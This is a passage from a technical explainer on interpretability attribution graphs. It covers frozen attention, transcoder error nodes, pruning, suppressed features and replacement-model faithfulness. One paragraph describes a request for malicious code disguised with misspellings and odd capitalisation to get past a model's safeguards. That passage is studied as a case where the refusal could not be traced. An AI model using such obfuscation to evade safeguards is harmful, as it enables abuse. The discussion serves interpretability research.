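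These graphs still need checking. A replacement for attention also only approximates the original, and Kamath and colleagues found large errors when they modelled attention layers with features, though they used different methods and a different model. Grouping programs would also have to change, because the site lists the pairs in a panel of connections for each node. A program that reads only ordinary edges would miss the graph's explanation of the attention.

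*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) takes a narrower approach. It trains a model further so that its heads attend to far fewer positions. On versions of GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, this cut the time needed to find which heads and positions carry a graph's edges from several hours to several minutes. The resulting graph is easier to read, but it describes the retrained model, not the original. It also doesn't explain why a head attends to the positions that carry an edge.

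*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) describes a method that measures how queries and keys vary together under two conditions that differ only in one property, without needing a dictionary of features. Subtracting one result from the other isolates the part of the QK circuit that responds to that property. Researchers must choose the property first, so the method seems better suited to testing a guess than to finding one. It could help with the World War II question because, in large models, it recovers parts of the QK circuit that handle binding, the kind of tagging that Ameisen and colleagues offered as an alternative explanation.

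### Comparing frozen and free attention

Most published graphs still have frozen attention, so readers need to recognize when that matters. A direct edge from an input token to the output is suspicious if other tokens could have served the same role. The World War II question has three letters to choose from, and the graph doesn't show why the model chose one over the others. The direct edge from "Dallas" to "Austin" is less worrying because the prompt names only one city.

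Changing the question can reveal this gap. If we ask when the American Civil War ended and keep the same three options, the right answer becomes "C". If the new graph differs from the old one only in that its edges start at "C", then both graphs are missing the part of the computation that depends on the question.

An experiment on the original model is more conclusive. We remove the feature twice, once with all attention patterns held at their original values and once with the model free to recompute them. In the invented example, removing the "correct answer" feature lowers the input to "B" from 8.0 to 7.9 with attention frozen, and from 8.0 to 3.3 with attention free. The difference between the two results is the part of the effect that depends on changes in attention, and the graph contains none of it. An intervention done only with frozen attention will agree with the graph here, because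 both leave out those changes.

A small difference is harder to interpret, because other heads may compensate. Kamath and colleagues suspect that when one head stops attending to a position, a head in a later layer starts to. They needed to steer fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect when they froze all the others. A third run in which only the heads under study are free to change would help check for this. If the effect is larger than with all attention free, the rest of the model was probably compensating.

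"National" in the acronym prompt would be a good word to test this way. If suppressing its features makes "DAG" less likely only when attention is free, then Ameisen and colleagues were right that it works by directing attention. If the answer doesn't change in any of the three runs, then "National" probably does as little as the graph suggests.

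## What do error nodes and pruning hide?

Nothing in an attribution graph shows that attention was frozen, so a reader has to know to look for it. The transcoder's failures to imitate the MLPs are easier to find because the graph marks them with error nodes. However, pruning can hide these failures because it removes anything with little influence, including some error nodes.

### Where the error comes from

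At each layer and token position, the error node is the true MLP output minus the transcoder's estimate. Ameisen and colleagues call the unexplained part of the model its "dark matter". They attribute it partly to the limited number of features, because even tens of millions don't cover every concept a model might know about. If no feature represents a small town in Texas, the MLP's output about that town goes into the error node, except for what related features can approximate.

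The training penalty on using many features at once is probably another cause. An MLP may make hundreds of small adjustments to a vector, and using a separate feature for each would increase the penalty by more than it reduced the error.

We can trace back from a feature because its encoder row specifies what it responds to. An error node has no encoder because it is only the remainder from a subtraction. Earlier layers of the original model caused the error, but the graph has no edges showing how. The edges out of an error node are exact, so we know how much it contributes to each later feature, but not what it represents or which words of the prompt it depends on.

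### How much is missing

The table shows how much of the MLP outputs several transcoders fail to reproduce.

| Original model | Transcoder | Reported | Share missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer research model | Cross-layer, 10 million features | March 2025 | about 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Cross-layer, 30 million features | March 2025 | 21.7% |
| GPT-2 | Per-layer, with skip connections | 2025 | 22.6% |
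| GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B | Cross-layer | 2026 | about 20–30% |

The first two figures come from Ameisen and colleagues, the third from the survey by Lindsey and colleagues, and the last from Draye and colleagues. The figures are only roughly comparable, because the models differ and a transcoder can lower its error by using more features at once. The transcoder for the 18-layer model used an average of 88 features per token.

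The 11.5% error is probably a squared quantity, as reconstruction errors usually are. If so, the missing vector is about a third as long as the MLP output it belongs to (the square root of 0.115 is 0.34), and nearly half as long for Haiku. Edge weights depend on this length, not on its square. The figures are also averages, so the error can be much larger on a particular prompt.

Transcoders from other groups seem to perform in the same range. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* reports 59% token accuracy for its best cross-layer transcoder, with an average of 79 active features, and describes this as consistent with Ameisen and colleagues' results. The circuit-tracer library from Hanna and colleagues supports ready-made transcoders for models of up to 27 billion parameters, but its package page doesn't list their reconstruction errors, so users have to measure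 them.

A lower reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a better graph. Lindsey and colleagues gave per-layer transcoders a skip connection, which passes part of the input straight to the output through a learned linear map. On GPT-2, this lowered the reconstruction error but did not increase the share of the answer that the graphs traced back to the prompt. They suspect that the skip connections carry errors forward from earlier layers.

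They also trained one of these transcoders further to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to GPT-2's. The gap between the two sets of predictions, measured by KL divergence, shrank from 0.33 to 0.20, but the share of influence that traced back to the prompt fell from 0.723 to 0.705. Draye and colleagues tried training for that share directly and got unstable, noisy results.

### Two scores for a whole graph

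Ameisen and colleagues therefore also score the graphs themselves. The section on merging described a backward walk from the output to a token or an error node, and both scores are easiest to understand in terms of that walk.

The replacement score is the probability that the walk ends at a token:

replacement = influence of tokens / (influence of tokens + influence of error nodes)

In the toy graph from the first section, "Dallas" has an influence of 0.45, "capital" 0.4 and the error node 0.15. The replacement score is (0.45 + 0.4) / 1 = 0.85.

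The completeness score looks at one jump at a time. It is

completeness = Σ I_n (1 − e_n) / Σ I_n

where I_n is the influence of node n, e_n is the share of its input that comes directly from error nodes, and the sums run over all nodes that have inputs. The output counts with a weight of 1, or with its probability if there are several candidates. In the toy graph, only feature F takes anything from an error node (25%), so the score is (1 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 1) / (1 + 0.6 + 0.4) = 0.925.

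A program could also include the tokens and error nodes in the sums and count them as fully explained, since they have no inputs from errors. The toy graph would then score 0.95. We should therefore check which nodes each program counts before comparing their completeness scores. Draye and colleagues, for example, report about 0.95 for their transcoders, with a replacement score of about 0.8.

Neither score depends on whether anyone understands the features, so a feature that responds to an unintelligible mixture of texts counts as explained, just as the "Texas" feature does. Ameisen and colleagues consider the gap between how people interpret features and what the features represent to be another major source of error. Neither score measures that gap.

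### Why longer paths lose more

Ameisen and colleagues compare two graphs of their 18-layer model for a sentence about patents, "Examiner interviews are available via", which continues with "telephone".

| Transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The completeness scores are nearly equal because error nodes supply about a fifth of an average node's input in both graphs. The replacement scores differ because that loss recurs at every step, and the per-layer graph has more steps. If every step loses a fifth, a path of two steps keeps 0.8² = 64% of its strength and a path of four steps keeps 0.8⁴ = 41%.

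There is also an exact relation between the scores, which follows from their definitions:

1 − completeness = (1 − replacement) / L

where L is the average number of jumps in the backward walk. The probability of ending at an error node is the sum of I_n e_n over all nodes with inputs. The sum of I_n is the average number of jumps, because the walk makes one jump from each such node it visits. Dividing the first sum by the second gives the average loss per jump. In the toy graph, every walk takes two jumps, and 0.15 / 2 = 0.075, as expected.

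For the two "telephone" graphs, the relation gives an average of about 2.0 jumps with the cross-layer transcoder (0.39 / 0.20) and 2.9 with the per-layer one (0.63 / 0.22). This assumes that the completeness scores exclude nodes without inputs. The assumption is probably right, because if the scores included those nodes, the cross-layer walk would average barely one jump, with almost no features between the prompt and the output.

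A good completeness score is therefore weak evidence for a claim about a long path. An explanation that runs from a word in the prompt to the answer also needs a good replacement score.

### When one missing feature breaks a chain

Sometimes the transcoder misses an entire step, and then nothing further back on that path is visible. Ameisen and colleagues call this chain-breaking and consider it a particular risk when a model amplifies the same information layer after layer. An average loss per step doesn't describe these cases, since it applies only when some of the input gets through at each step.

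For example, the per-layer graph for "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" contains a chain of seven Copenhagen features. If the transcoders had an independent 95% chance of capturing each feature, they would capture the whole chain only about 70% of the time (0.95⁷). The cross-layer graph collapses the chain, so there are far fewer points where a missed feature could break the path.

A broken chain can also lead a reader to the wrong explanation. Suppose the output "Austin" takes 60% of its input from a Texas feature, which "Dallas" activates, and 40% directly from "Dallas". If the transcoder has no Texas feature, and no other feature replaces it, an error node supplies the 60% instead. The only path from the prompt to the answer is then the direct one. A reader who ignores error nodes will conclude that the model has memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, even though most of the input came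 through Texas.

Missing features therefore tend to make a model look as if it takes more shortcuts than it does. Although an error node has no name, its layer and token position offer a clue to what is missing. In this example, a large error node in the middle layers at "Dallas" would suggest that the model computed something there that the graph doesn't show.

### A refusal with no traceable cause

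In Ameisen and colleagues' most extreme example, a user asks for a malicious program and disguises the request with misspellings and mixed capital and small letters. The model refuses anyway. The graph contains features related to refusal where the reply begins. But almost all the nodes on the disguised words are error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

Several explanations would fit that graph. The model may have worked out what the words meant, reacted to one fragment that was still readable, or treated the odd spelling itself as suspicious. Each explanation leads to different predictions about similar requests. If the model understood the words, it should also refuse a version with different misspellings, but if it reacted to a readable fragment, it might not.

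Error nodes hide the most on unusual prompts because a transcoder learns the features that most reduce its error on its training text. A feature for "Texas" helps on many pages, but a feature for a particular misspelling would barely reduce the error because that misspelling may never occur again. Ameisen and colleagues say the prevalence of error nodes may not be surprising here because this prompt is far from typical text. Published averages are a poor guide to such cases. For example, the researchers' own graph scores come from 260 short passages of ordinary text that the model continued correctly.

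This is a problem because attempts to bypass a model's safeguards are often deliberately unusual. It also arises elsewhere. Lindsey and colleagues report that in many cases error nodes are too common for them to trace the important circuits.

A supernode diagram can make such a graph look more complete than it is. An annotator who groups only the features could draw an arrow from "harmful request" to "refusal" and leave out the error nodes. The arrow might be accurate, but the diagram wouldn't show how the model recognised the request as harmful, which is what most people would want to know.

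### What pruning removes

Pruning can remove a feature from the graph a reader sees, even if the transcoder captured it. Ameisen and colleagues pruned a graph for another invented acronym at four thresholds and counted the input from removed nodes as error.

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

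Lowering the pruning threshold from 0.95 to 0.9 removes 99 nodes and reduces completeness by only 0.04. Lowering it from 0.8 to 0.7 removes 28 nodes and reduces completeness by 0.12, about ten times as much per node. At 0.7, 42% of the input to an average node comes from sources the reader can't see.

People still use such strict thresholds because a graph with 27 nodes is much easier to read. The links to Hanna and colleagues' two published case studies set the threshold to 0.6 for a version of the Dallas prompt and 0.7 for a Spanish prompt about Michael Jordan. The same threshold can lower the completeness score by different amounts on different prompts, so it makes sense to report the score after pruning as well as the threshold.

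Long prompts can lose features even before pruning. By default, the circuit-tracer library limits a graph to 7,500 feature nodes. If each token has 100 active features, a prompt reaches that limit after 75 tokens.

Pruning can also make a graph look cleaner by removing error nodes. There is one error node for every layer and token, and Ameisen and colleagues' algorithm ranks them together with the features. In a model with 17 transcoder layers, a ten-token prompt has 170 error nodes. If each had an influence of 0.2%, they would account for 34% of the output, but pruning every node with an influence below 1% would remove them all.

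Counting removed nodes as error corrects for this, but their contributions can cancel existing error. Lindsey and colleagues add a removed node's contribution to the error node at the same layer and position before taking absolute values. Suppose a feature receives 4 from a node we keep, 2 from a node we prune and −2 from the error node at the pruned node's layer and position. Before pruning, error supplies 2 / 8 = 25% of its input. Afterwards, the 2 and the −2 cancel, so the feature seems fully explained, and the score has improved even though pruning discarded information. Adding the absolute values separately would avoid this and give an error share of 4 / 8 = 50%.

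Finally, a published diagram contains less than the pruned graph. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't score their supernode diagrams, because these often leave out dull but necessary parts, such as features that mean "this is a math problem". Leaving them out is reasonable for an illustration, but a completeness score of 0.70 then applies only to the graph behind the diagram.

### How pruning thins out a group

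The pruning algorithm evaluates each feature separately, before anyone groups them, so a concept split over many features is more likely to be pruned. Suppose the cut-off is an influence of 0.02. A single Texas feature with an influence of 0.10 would survive. If a larger transcoder splits it into ten narrower features with an influence of 0.01 each, pruning removes them all, although their combined influence is still 0.10. A larger transcoder can therefore reduce the reconstruction error and still make a concept more likely to disappear from the graph.

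More often, a group loses only some of its members. If "Texas" consists of two features with influences of 0.05 and 0.04 and four with 0.01 each, the same cut-off keeps only the first two, which have 0.09 of the group's original 0.13 influence. The group still has the right name, but its outgoing arrows are too weak. It may also look more uniform than it is, because the input-share check from the section on merging can't include the pruned members.

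Edge pruning can remove most of the visible causes of a minor group member that survived node pruning. The algorithm scores an edge by multiplying its share of the target's input by the target's influence. An edge that supplies 1% of the input to a node with an influence of 0.6 scores 0.006. An edge that supplies half the input to a node with an influence of 0.01 scores 0.005, so the algorithm removes it first.

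One remedy is to group features before pruning, then keep or drop whole groups according to their combined influence. This is impractical by hand, but a program could do it. An annotator can get part of the benefit by returning to the unpruned graph after grouping and looking for removed features that respond to the same words and feed the same nodes.

### An error share for each supernode

The scores above describe a whole graph, but a diagram usually makes its main claim about one or two boxes. We can apply the same idea to a single supernode S:

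error share(S) = Σ I_m e_m / Σ I_m

The sums run over the members m of the group, and I_m and e_m are each member's influence and error share, as in the completeness score. Grouping F and G from the toy graph gives (0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0) / 1 = 15%. Ameisen and colleagues don't report such a score for supernodes, so the score here is an inference from their definitions, not an established measure.

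An invented version of the Dallas graph shows why it is useful. For simplicity, each box behaves like a single node.

| Box | Where its input comes from | Influence | Error share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output "Austin" | "say Austin" | 1.00 | 0% |
| "say Austin" | 60% "say a capital", 20% "Texas", 20% "Dallas" | 1.00 | 0% |
| "say a capital" | The token "capital" | 0.60 | 0% |
| "Dallas" | The token "Dallas" | 0.22 | 0% |
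| "Texas" | 10% "Dallas", 90% error nodes | 0.20 | 90% |

The error nodes have a total influence of 0.20 × 0.9 = 0.18, so the replacement score is 0.82. The completeness score is 1 − 0.18 / 3.02 = 0.94. Both are much better than the scores for the real "telephone" graphs. Yet the step from Dallas to Texas, which the diagram is meant to show, accounts for only a tenth of the input to "Texas", and the source of the rest is unknown.

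The graph's completeness score hides this because it equals 1 minus the average error share of its nodes, weighted by influence. "Texas" has only about 7% of the total weight here, so the score would hardly change even if "Texas" had no explained cause.

The simple version of the error share can be too low when a group's members feed one another. Suppose the first of the seven Copenhagen features took all its input from an error node, each of the others took all its input from the one before, and the last supplied all the input to the output. All seven would have the same influence, but only the first would take input directly from an error node. The group's error share would therefore be 1/7, about 14%, even though all the group's input would trace back to that error node.

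A better version starts the backward walk at each member, records how often it ends at an error node, and averages the results, weighted by influence. It gives 100% for the Copenhagen chain. It also picks up errors further upstream. "Say Austin" has a direct error share of 0% in the table, but 18% of its input traces back to error nodes through "Texas". The calculation uses the matrix B from the first section, so it doesn't require running the model again. It should use the unpruned graph, because removing nodes distorts the result.

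If "Texas" has a high error share, a diagram shouldn't present "Dallas" as its cause without a separate experiment, and it should show the unexplained input as its own arrow. The group may still represent Texas and promote "say Austin", so a high error share doesn't show that a group's name is wrong or that the group is unimportant.

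## What happens to silent and suppressing features?

An attribution graph shows only the features that were active on its prompt, but a model sometimes gives an answer because a feature stayed off. That feature has no node, so a more accurate transcoder or gentler pruning wouldn't bring it into the graph. Features that are active but work against the answer do get nodes, but node influence ignores signs, so a reader can easily mistake them for features that support it.

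### Why a silent feature leaves no trace

Every edge out of a silent feature has a weight of zero, so the feature contributes nothing to the output. We can therefore leave it out if we only want to know what pushed the model towards its answer, but not if we want to know why the model didn't do something else.

A silent feature can still receive input. Suppose a feature needs an input above 2 to become active, and gets 6 from one source and −9 from another. The total is −3, so it stays off. Without the second source, the feature would be active, but the graph omits the edge from that source because the silent feature has no node.

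The most effective suppressors are the hardest to see in an attribution graph. If a suppressor only weakens its target, the target's node and the negative edge to it remain visible, but both disappear if it silences the target completely. A suppressor with no other effect then has no influence on the output in the graph, so pruning removes it too.

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes only active features matter, and that this can be false. They rely on the assumption because it reduces tens of millions of features to a number people can study.

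### Michael Batkin and Michael Jordan

The best-documented case comes from Lindsey and colleagues' study of why Haiku sometimes makes things up. Without chat formatting, Haiku continues "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". Batkin is an invented name, but a sentence like this nearly always ends with a sport, so guessing one is reasonable. When a user asks in a chat which sport Batkin plays, Haiku apologises and says it can't find a record of him.

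In the graph for the start of the apology, sports features push the model to name a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighs them and pushes it to apologise. The "can't answer" features get input directly from features that fire on chat prompts in general, which suggests that Haiku declines by default. They also get input from "unknown name" features, which respond to the parts of Batkin's name and to a general feature for first names.

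If declining is the default, something has to turn it off when the model can answer. The researchers suspected that features for familiar people and topics do this. They asked the same question about Michael Jordan, which Haiku answers with "Basketball", and traced the inputs to the "can't answer" features. These features were all inactive or weaker than on the Batkin prompt. Features related to Michael Jordan were activating "known answer" and "known entity" features, which were inhibiting the "can't answer" features.

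Steering mostly supported this account. Activating the "known answer" and "known entity" features on the Batkin prompt made Haiku name a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. Inhibiting the "known answer" features on the Jordan prompt sometimes produced replies such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make Haiku decline to answer about Jordan. The interventions also had to be very strong compared with the features' normal activations, so Lindsey and colleagues think they have found only part of the mechanism.

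### A confident false answer

The same mechanism can misfire. When a user asks for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku names "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a well-known paper he didn't write. For Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors, Haiku says it can't confidently name one.

On the Karpathy prompt, several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features from the Jordan prompt were active, though more weakly, and were inhibiting the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features. When the researchers suppressed the "known answer" and "known entity" features strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer. The likely explanation is that Haiku recognised Karpathy's name and this turned off the default, even though it couldn't recall a paper of his.

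These invented numbers illustrate how the three prompts differ. Each column lists the inputs to one "can't answer" feature, which again becomes active only if its inputs total more than 2.

| Source of input | Batkin | Jordan | Karpathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat features | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| "Unknown name" features | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| "Known answer" features | 0 | −9 | −6 |
| Total | 9 | −3 | 1 |
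| Active? | Yes | No | No |

A supernode diagram of the Karpathy prompt alone would probably run from "Karpathy" through "deep learning" to the paper's title. The diagram could explain why Haiku chose this paper over others, but not why it named a paper at all. The "can't answer" box would be missing, and a reader would have no reason to look for it.

A diagram of the Jordan prompt alone has the same gap. It would show Jordan leading to basketball and the word "sport" leading the model to name a sport, but not that Haiku might have declined to answer. The Batkin diagram would include the "can't answer" features but omit the "known answer" features that could have switched them off, because those are silent on that prompt.

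### Contrasting two prompts

We can find some of these missing features by comparing prompts. The method has four steps.

1. Write two prompts that differ in one respect and lead to different kinds of answer.
2. Build a graph for each.
3. List the features that are active in either graph.
4. For those that are active in only one, calculate their inputs on both prompts.

The last step is possible because a researcher can add a chosen inactive feature to a graph and trace its inputs like those of any other node. In the table, the total input falls from 9 on the Batkin prompt to −3 on the Jordan prompt, a drop of 12. The "known answer" features account for 9 of that drop, and the loss of input from "unknown name" features accounts for the other 3.

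Real prompt pairs differ in more than one way. Jordan and Batkin differ in fame, but they also have different surnames, and only Jordan is associated with basketball. Many features will therefore differ for reasons unrelated to whether the model declines to answer. Feature splitting adds false alarms, since a feature may be silent on one prompt only because a near-duplicate is active instead. Using several pairs helps, because the features that matter should differ in most of them.

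A third prompt can help separate relevant differences from incidental ones. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which builds graphs from small parts of a model's weights instead of transcoder features, compares "The princess lost her crown" with "The prince lost his crown". The model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 in the first and "his" 0.512 in the second. Six of these parts were enough to reproduce the "her" prediction, and the same six worked for "The lady lost her crown". Differences between the "princess" and "lady" graphs are therefore unlikely to explain the choice of pronoun.

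The main limitation of contrasting prompts is that the researcher has to guess which contrast will be revealing. Someone puzzled by the Karpathy answer might compare its prompt with one about another famous researcher for whom Haiku names a real paper. The "can't answer" features could be silent on both, and the comparison would then miss them. Ameisen and colleagues expect contrasting pairs to be important in future work, but concede that needing a hypothesis loses some of the benefit of their method, which is meant to let researchers explore without one.

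It might seem easier to ignore individual prompts and look at the fixed weights between features, since a strong negative weight should reveal a suppressor. However, many large weights connect features that are never active together, so they have no effect in practice. To filter these out, Ameisen and colleagues multiply each weight by a measure of how often the two features occur together:

adjusted weight = V × E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t]

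Here V is the fixed weight from source s to target t, a_s and a_t are their activations, and E is an average over a large body of text. If s always silences t, one of the two activations is always zero, so their product and the adjusted weight are zero too. The filter therefore removes perfect suppressors along with the irrelevant weights.

### Looking for features that are one ablation away

Ameisen and colleagues also suggest a possible way to search for suppressed features without a hypothesis. Researchers could ablate active features (switch them off) and record which silent features become active. A feature that is "one ablation away" from being active is a natural candidate for something the model suppressed. They don't report trying this.

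For direct effects, the test is simple. If a silent feature t has total input h_t and threshold θ_t, switching off source s activates it when

h_t − A(s→t) > θ_t

where A(s→t) is the edge from s to t. Removing a negative edge raises the input, so this picks out suppressors.

The number of ablations seems manageable. With about 235 active features per token, a 20-token prompt for Haiku would require around 4,700 ablations. Checking every silent feature separately would mean testing millions of features.

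A more serious problem is that suppressors often work together. Suppose three "known answer" features equally share the suppression in the table above. On the Karpathy prompt, each contributes −2, so removing one raises the total from 1 to 3 and the "can't answer" feature becomes active. On the Jordan prompt, each contributes −3, so removing one raises the total from −3 to 0. That is still below the threshold, and the search would miss the "can't answer" feature. The method could therefore fail where suppression is strongest, and feature splitting would worsen the problem by spreading the suppression over more features.

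Switching off a whole supernode would find the feature on both prompts, but only if someone had already grouped the right suppressors. The search would probably also find many features that were just below their thresholds and don't affect the answer, so researchers would still need to activate each candidate and check whether the model's answer changes.

### Active features that oppose the answer

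Suppressors that act directly on the output are easier to find, but their influence scores can be misleading. Suppose the output "Austin" receives +10 from one feature and −9 from another, for a net input of 1. Removing the second feature would raise the net input to 10. Node influence uses absolute values, so the first feature gets 10/19 (53%) of the influence and the second gets 9/19 (47%). It is fair to score them as almost equally important, but the scores don't show that the second feature opposes the answer.

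This is an easy mistake because some suppressors also look like supporters in other ways. In the graph for the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues noticed a feature in a late layer that is active when "Austin" is likely to come next but makes the model less likely to output it. In a poem, they found a similar feature for "rabbit", which lowers that word's score but raises those of "ra" and "bit". Such features are common in the last layers, and the researchers suspect these features regulate the model's confidence.

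Someone naming the first of these features from the texts that activate it would probably call it "say Austin", since "Austin" usually comes next in those texts. Patel and colleagues' pipeline could make this mistake because it relies mainly on such texts. The feature would then have high influence and a name suggesting that it promotes "Austin", so an annotator could easily put it in the same box as the features that do.

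The obvious alternatives to absolute values have their own problems.

| Treatment of negative edges | Share of the +10 source | Share of the −9 source |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute values | 53% | 47% |
| Set to zero | 100% | 0% |
| Keep the sign and divide by the net input | 1,000% | −900% |

Ameisen and colleagues mention the second option, which makes the suppressor disappear. The third option keeps the signs, but the shares become very large when positive and negative inputs nearly cancel. They are undefined when the net input is zero.

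A better option is to keep the absolute values but report supporting and opposing influence separately. A path supports the output if it has an even number of negative edges, because suppressing a suppressor helps the output. It opposes the output if the number is odd. Let B be the usual influence matrix, and let B± be the same matrix calculated from edges that keep their signs but are still divided by the sum of the absolute values. Then

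supporting influence = (B + B±) / 2

opposing influence = (B − B±) / 2

This works because B adds the two kinds of path together and B± subtracts one from the other. In the example, the first feature has 53% supporting influence and the second has 47% opposing influence. The split follows from the definitions and is not a published method. It doesn't help with silent features, since it covers only the paths in the graph.

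### Separate groups for suppressors

ADAG, the system by Arora and colleagues, makes some suppressors visible by giving them their own groups, with names that begin with "not". In the Dallas example from the section on merging, switching off "not[southern capitals]" raised the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 98.4%. The probability had little room to rise, but the odds in favour of "Austin" more than doubled, from about 28 to 1 to about 62 to 1.

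The other "not" groups had much less effect. The results for this question include eleven of them, and switching them off raised the probability of "Austin" in five cases, left it unchanged in three and lowered it in three. Except for "not[southern capitals]", switching off a "not" group never raised the probability above 96.9%, the same level the researchers got by switching off the apparently irrelevant "Las Vegas Nevada" group. A "not" in a group's name is therefore weak evidence that the group opposes the answer on a particular prompt.

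The same group can also have different effects on different questions. The table shows the probability of the correct capital after switching off each group.

| Group switched off | "Austin" | "Sacramento" | "Atlanta" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | about 94% | about 34% |
| "not[southern capitals]" | 98.4% | – | 26.6% |
| "not[major city capitals]" | 95.3% | 97.7% | 33.0% |
| "not[direct capital answers]" | 95.3% | 94.1% | 15.9% |

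Arora and colleagues state the starting probability only for "Austin". The other two probabilities are estimates, based on groups that seem to have had almost no effect.

Switching off "not[southern capitals]" made "Atlanta" less likely, although Atlanta is a southern capital. The model's most likely answer to that question was "Georgia", which rose to 72.3%. The group's name may still be right, because the group may push down both words but push "Georgia" down more. Removing it would then make "Georgia" more likely and "Atlanta" less likely. A change in probability shows only how a group affects one answer relative to the others. The group's effect on the "Atlanta" logit would show whether it suppresses that word itself.

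ADAG can also miss neurons that help the model choose between answers, because it selects neurons by their effect on the sum of the five highest logits. A neuron that adds 2 to the "Austin" logit and subtracts 2 from the "Oklahoma" logit widens the gap between them by 4, but ADAG would drop it because its total effect on the sum is zero. Tracing the difference between the two logits instead would give this neuron a score of 4 and keep it in the graph.

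## Does the replacement model compute as the original model does?

An attribution graph could have no error nodes, no missing features and perfect labels, and still be wrong, because its edges describe the local replacement model. That model's features might reach the right activations through different computations from the original model's. To test for this, Ameisen and colleagues perturb both models in the same way and compare the effects. They use the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for how closely the effects match.

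Matching outputs on the undisturbed prompt are not evidence that the two models compute the same way, because the correction added at each layer guarantees the match. A transcoder with random weights would also match exactly, as would one that always outputs zero and leaves the error nodes to supply everything.

Without the correction, the replacement for the 18-layer model matched the original's top token on only about half of the test prompts. The researchers had left out every token that the original predicted with 80% confidence or more, so easier prompts might give a much higher figure. For example, *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, on a different set of prompts. The paper concludes that poor transcoders can't explain why it found no circuits of a certain kind in that model. That conclusion seems too strong, since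 two models can predict the same next token through different computations.

Small errors also add up when transcoders replace every layer. *DifFRACT* (2026) makes this point about an image generator, where errors can build up over 16 layers and four passes through the model. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that transcoders could replace the last few layers of an image classifier with little loss, but did worse when they replaced all of them.

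Ameisen and colleagues point out that even a transcoder with zero error on its training text might have learned a different function, which would diverge from the original on unusual inputs. They hope to limit this by training on varied text and by making the transcoder match every layer's MLP output, not just the final answer, but neither measure guarantees faithfulness.

### Disturbing both models

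In one test, Ameisen and colleagues checked whether influence in the graph predicts effects in the original model. On 20 prompts, they switched off each feature in turn and recorded how much the activations of later features changed, relative to their normal values. They compared these changes with the switched-off feature's influence on each later feature in the graph. The Spearman correlation was 0.72, where 1 means that two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated. In the examples they plot, few pairs of features had high influence and no effect, or the reverse.

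This is a good result, but it is weaker than it looks. A rank correlation doesn't test whether the predicted sizes are right. Influence has no sign, so the researchers also ignored the sign of the measured changes, and the test therefore can't distinguish a feature that suppresses another from one that promotes it.

Some of the agreement is also expected, because if one feature writes directly into what another reads, and attention is frozen, the effect follows from the same linear weights that define the edge. Ameisen and colleagues say that experiments are almost certain to confirm such direct effects. Experiments are informative when they test indirect effects, such as whether suppressing A reduces C when A excites B and B excites C. The figure of 0.72 doesn't separate direct effects from indirect ones.

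A second test compares the models as wholes.

1. Run the original model and the local replacement model on a prompt, with attention frozen in both, and record their activations.
2. Disturb both models in the same way at one token position, for example by changing the activation of an early feature.
3. At each later layer, subtract the undisturbed activations from the disturbed ones to get the effect in each model.
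4. Compare the two effects.

One layer after the disturbance, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. To see what these numbers mean together, suppose that the effect in the replacement model is r times as long as in the original, and that c is the cosine similarity. If we divide the squared error by the squared length of the original's effect, we get

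error = 1 + r² − 2rc

With c = 0.8 and r = 1, the error is exactly 0.4, so the reported figures would fit effects that have the right size but point about 37 degrees away from the true direction. They would also fit effects that are off by the same angle and only 60% as long as they should be. A model that predicted no effect at all would have an error of 1, so the replacement model is clearly informative at this distance.

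The local replacement model's predictions of a disturbance's effect get worse over later layers. The predicted direction drifts gradually, but the predicted size can be badly wrong. If the predicted effect were three times too long and its cosine similarity to the true effect were still 0.8, the normalised squared error would be 5.2, compared with 1 for predicting no effect. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation factors cause the errors in size. In the original model, a disturbance that lengthens the residual stream also increases the divisor, which damps the effect. The local replacement model keeps the old divisor, so it lacks this damping.

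Larger transcoders had lower reconstruction errors but were slightly less faithful in direction and worse in magnitude. Choosing the transcoder with the lowest reconstruction error could therefore mean choosing a less faithful one. Per-layer transcoders did about as well as cross-layer ones overall. Their error was smaller after one layer but built up slightly faster over several.

These results seem at odds with Anthropic's case studies, where most interventions worked as expected, a tension Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge. They describe the case-study experiments as very coarse, which helps explain the difference. In those experiments, the researchers usually changed several features at once, checked only whether other features and outputs went up or down, and tried a range of layers before using the one with the largest effect. Errors in single features can cancel within a group, and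 a prediction can get the direction of a change right but its size wrong. The case studies therefore support a claim like "Texas features promote 'say Austin'" better than a claim about how much of the answer depends on those features.

### Copenhagen and Denmark

The cross-layer graph for "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" leaves out the chain of Copenhagen and Denmark features in the per-layer graph. Some of this simplification is harmless. In many models the residual stream grows longer from layer to layer, and normalisation divides by its length, so old information fades unless the model keeps rewriting it. For most purposes, several features that only rewrite "Copenhagen" can be treated as one step. But if the Denmark feature causes some of the later Copenhagen activity, the cross-layer graph omits a real dependence. Ameisen and colleagues say the cross-layer transcoder is unfaithful here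 to the extent that the original model also has this dependence.

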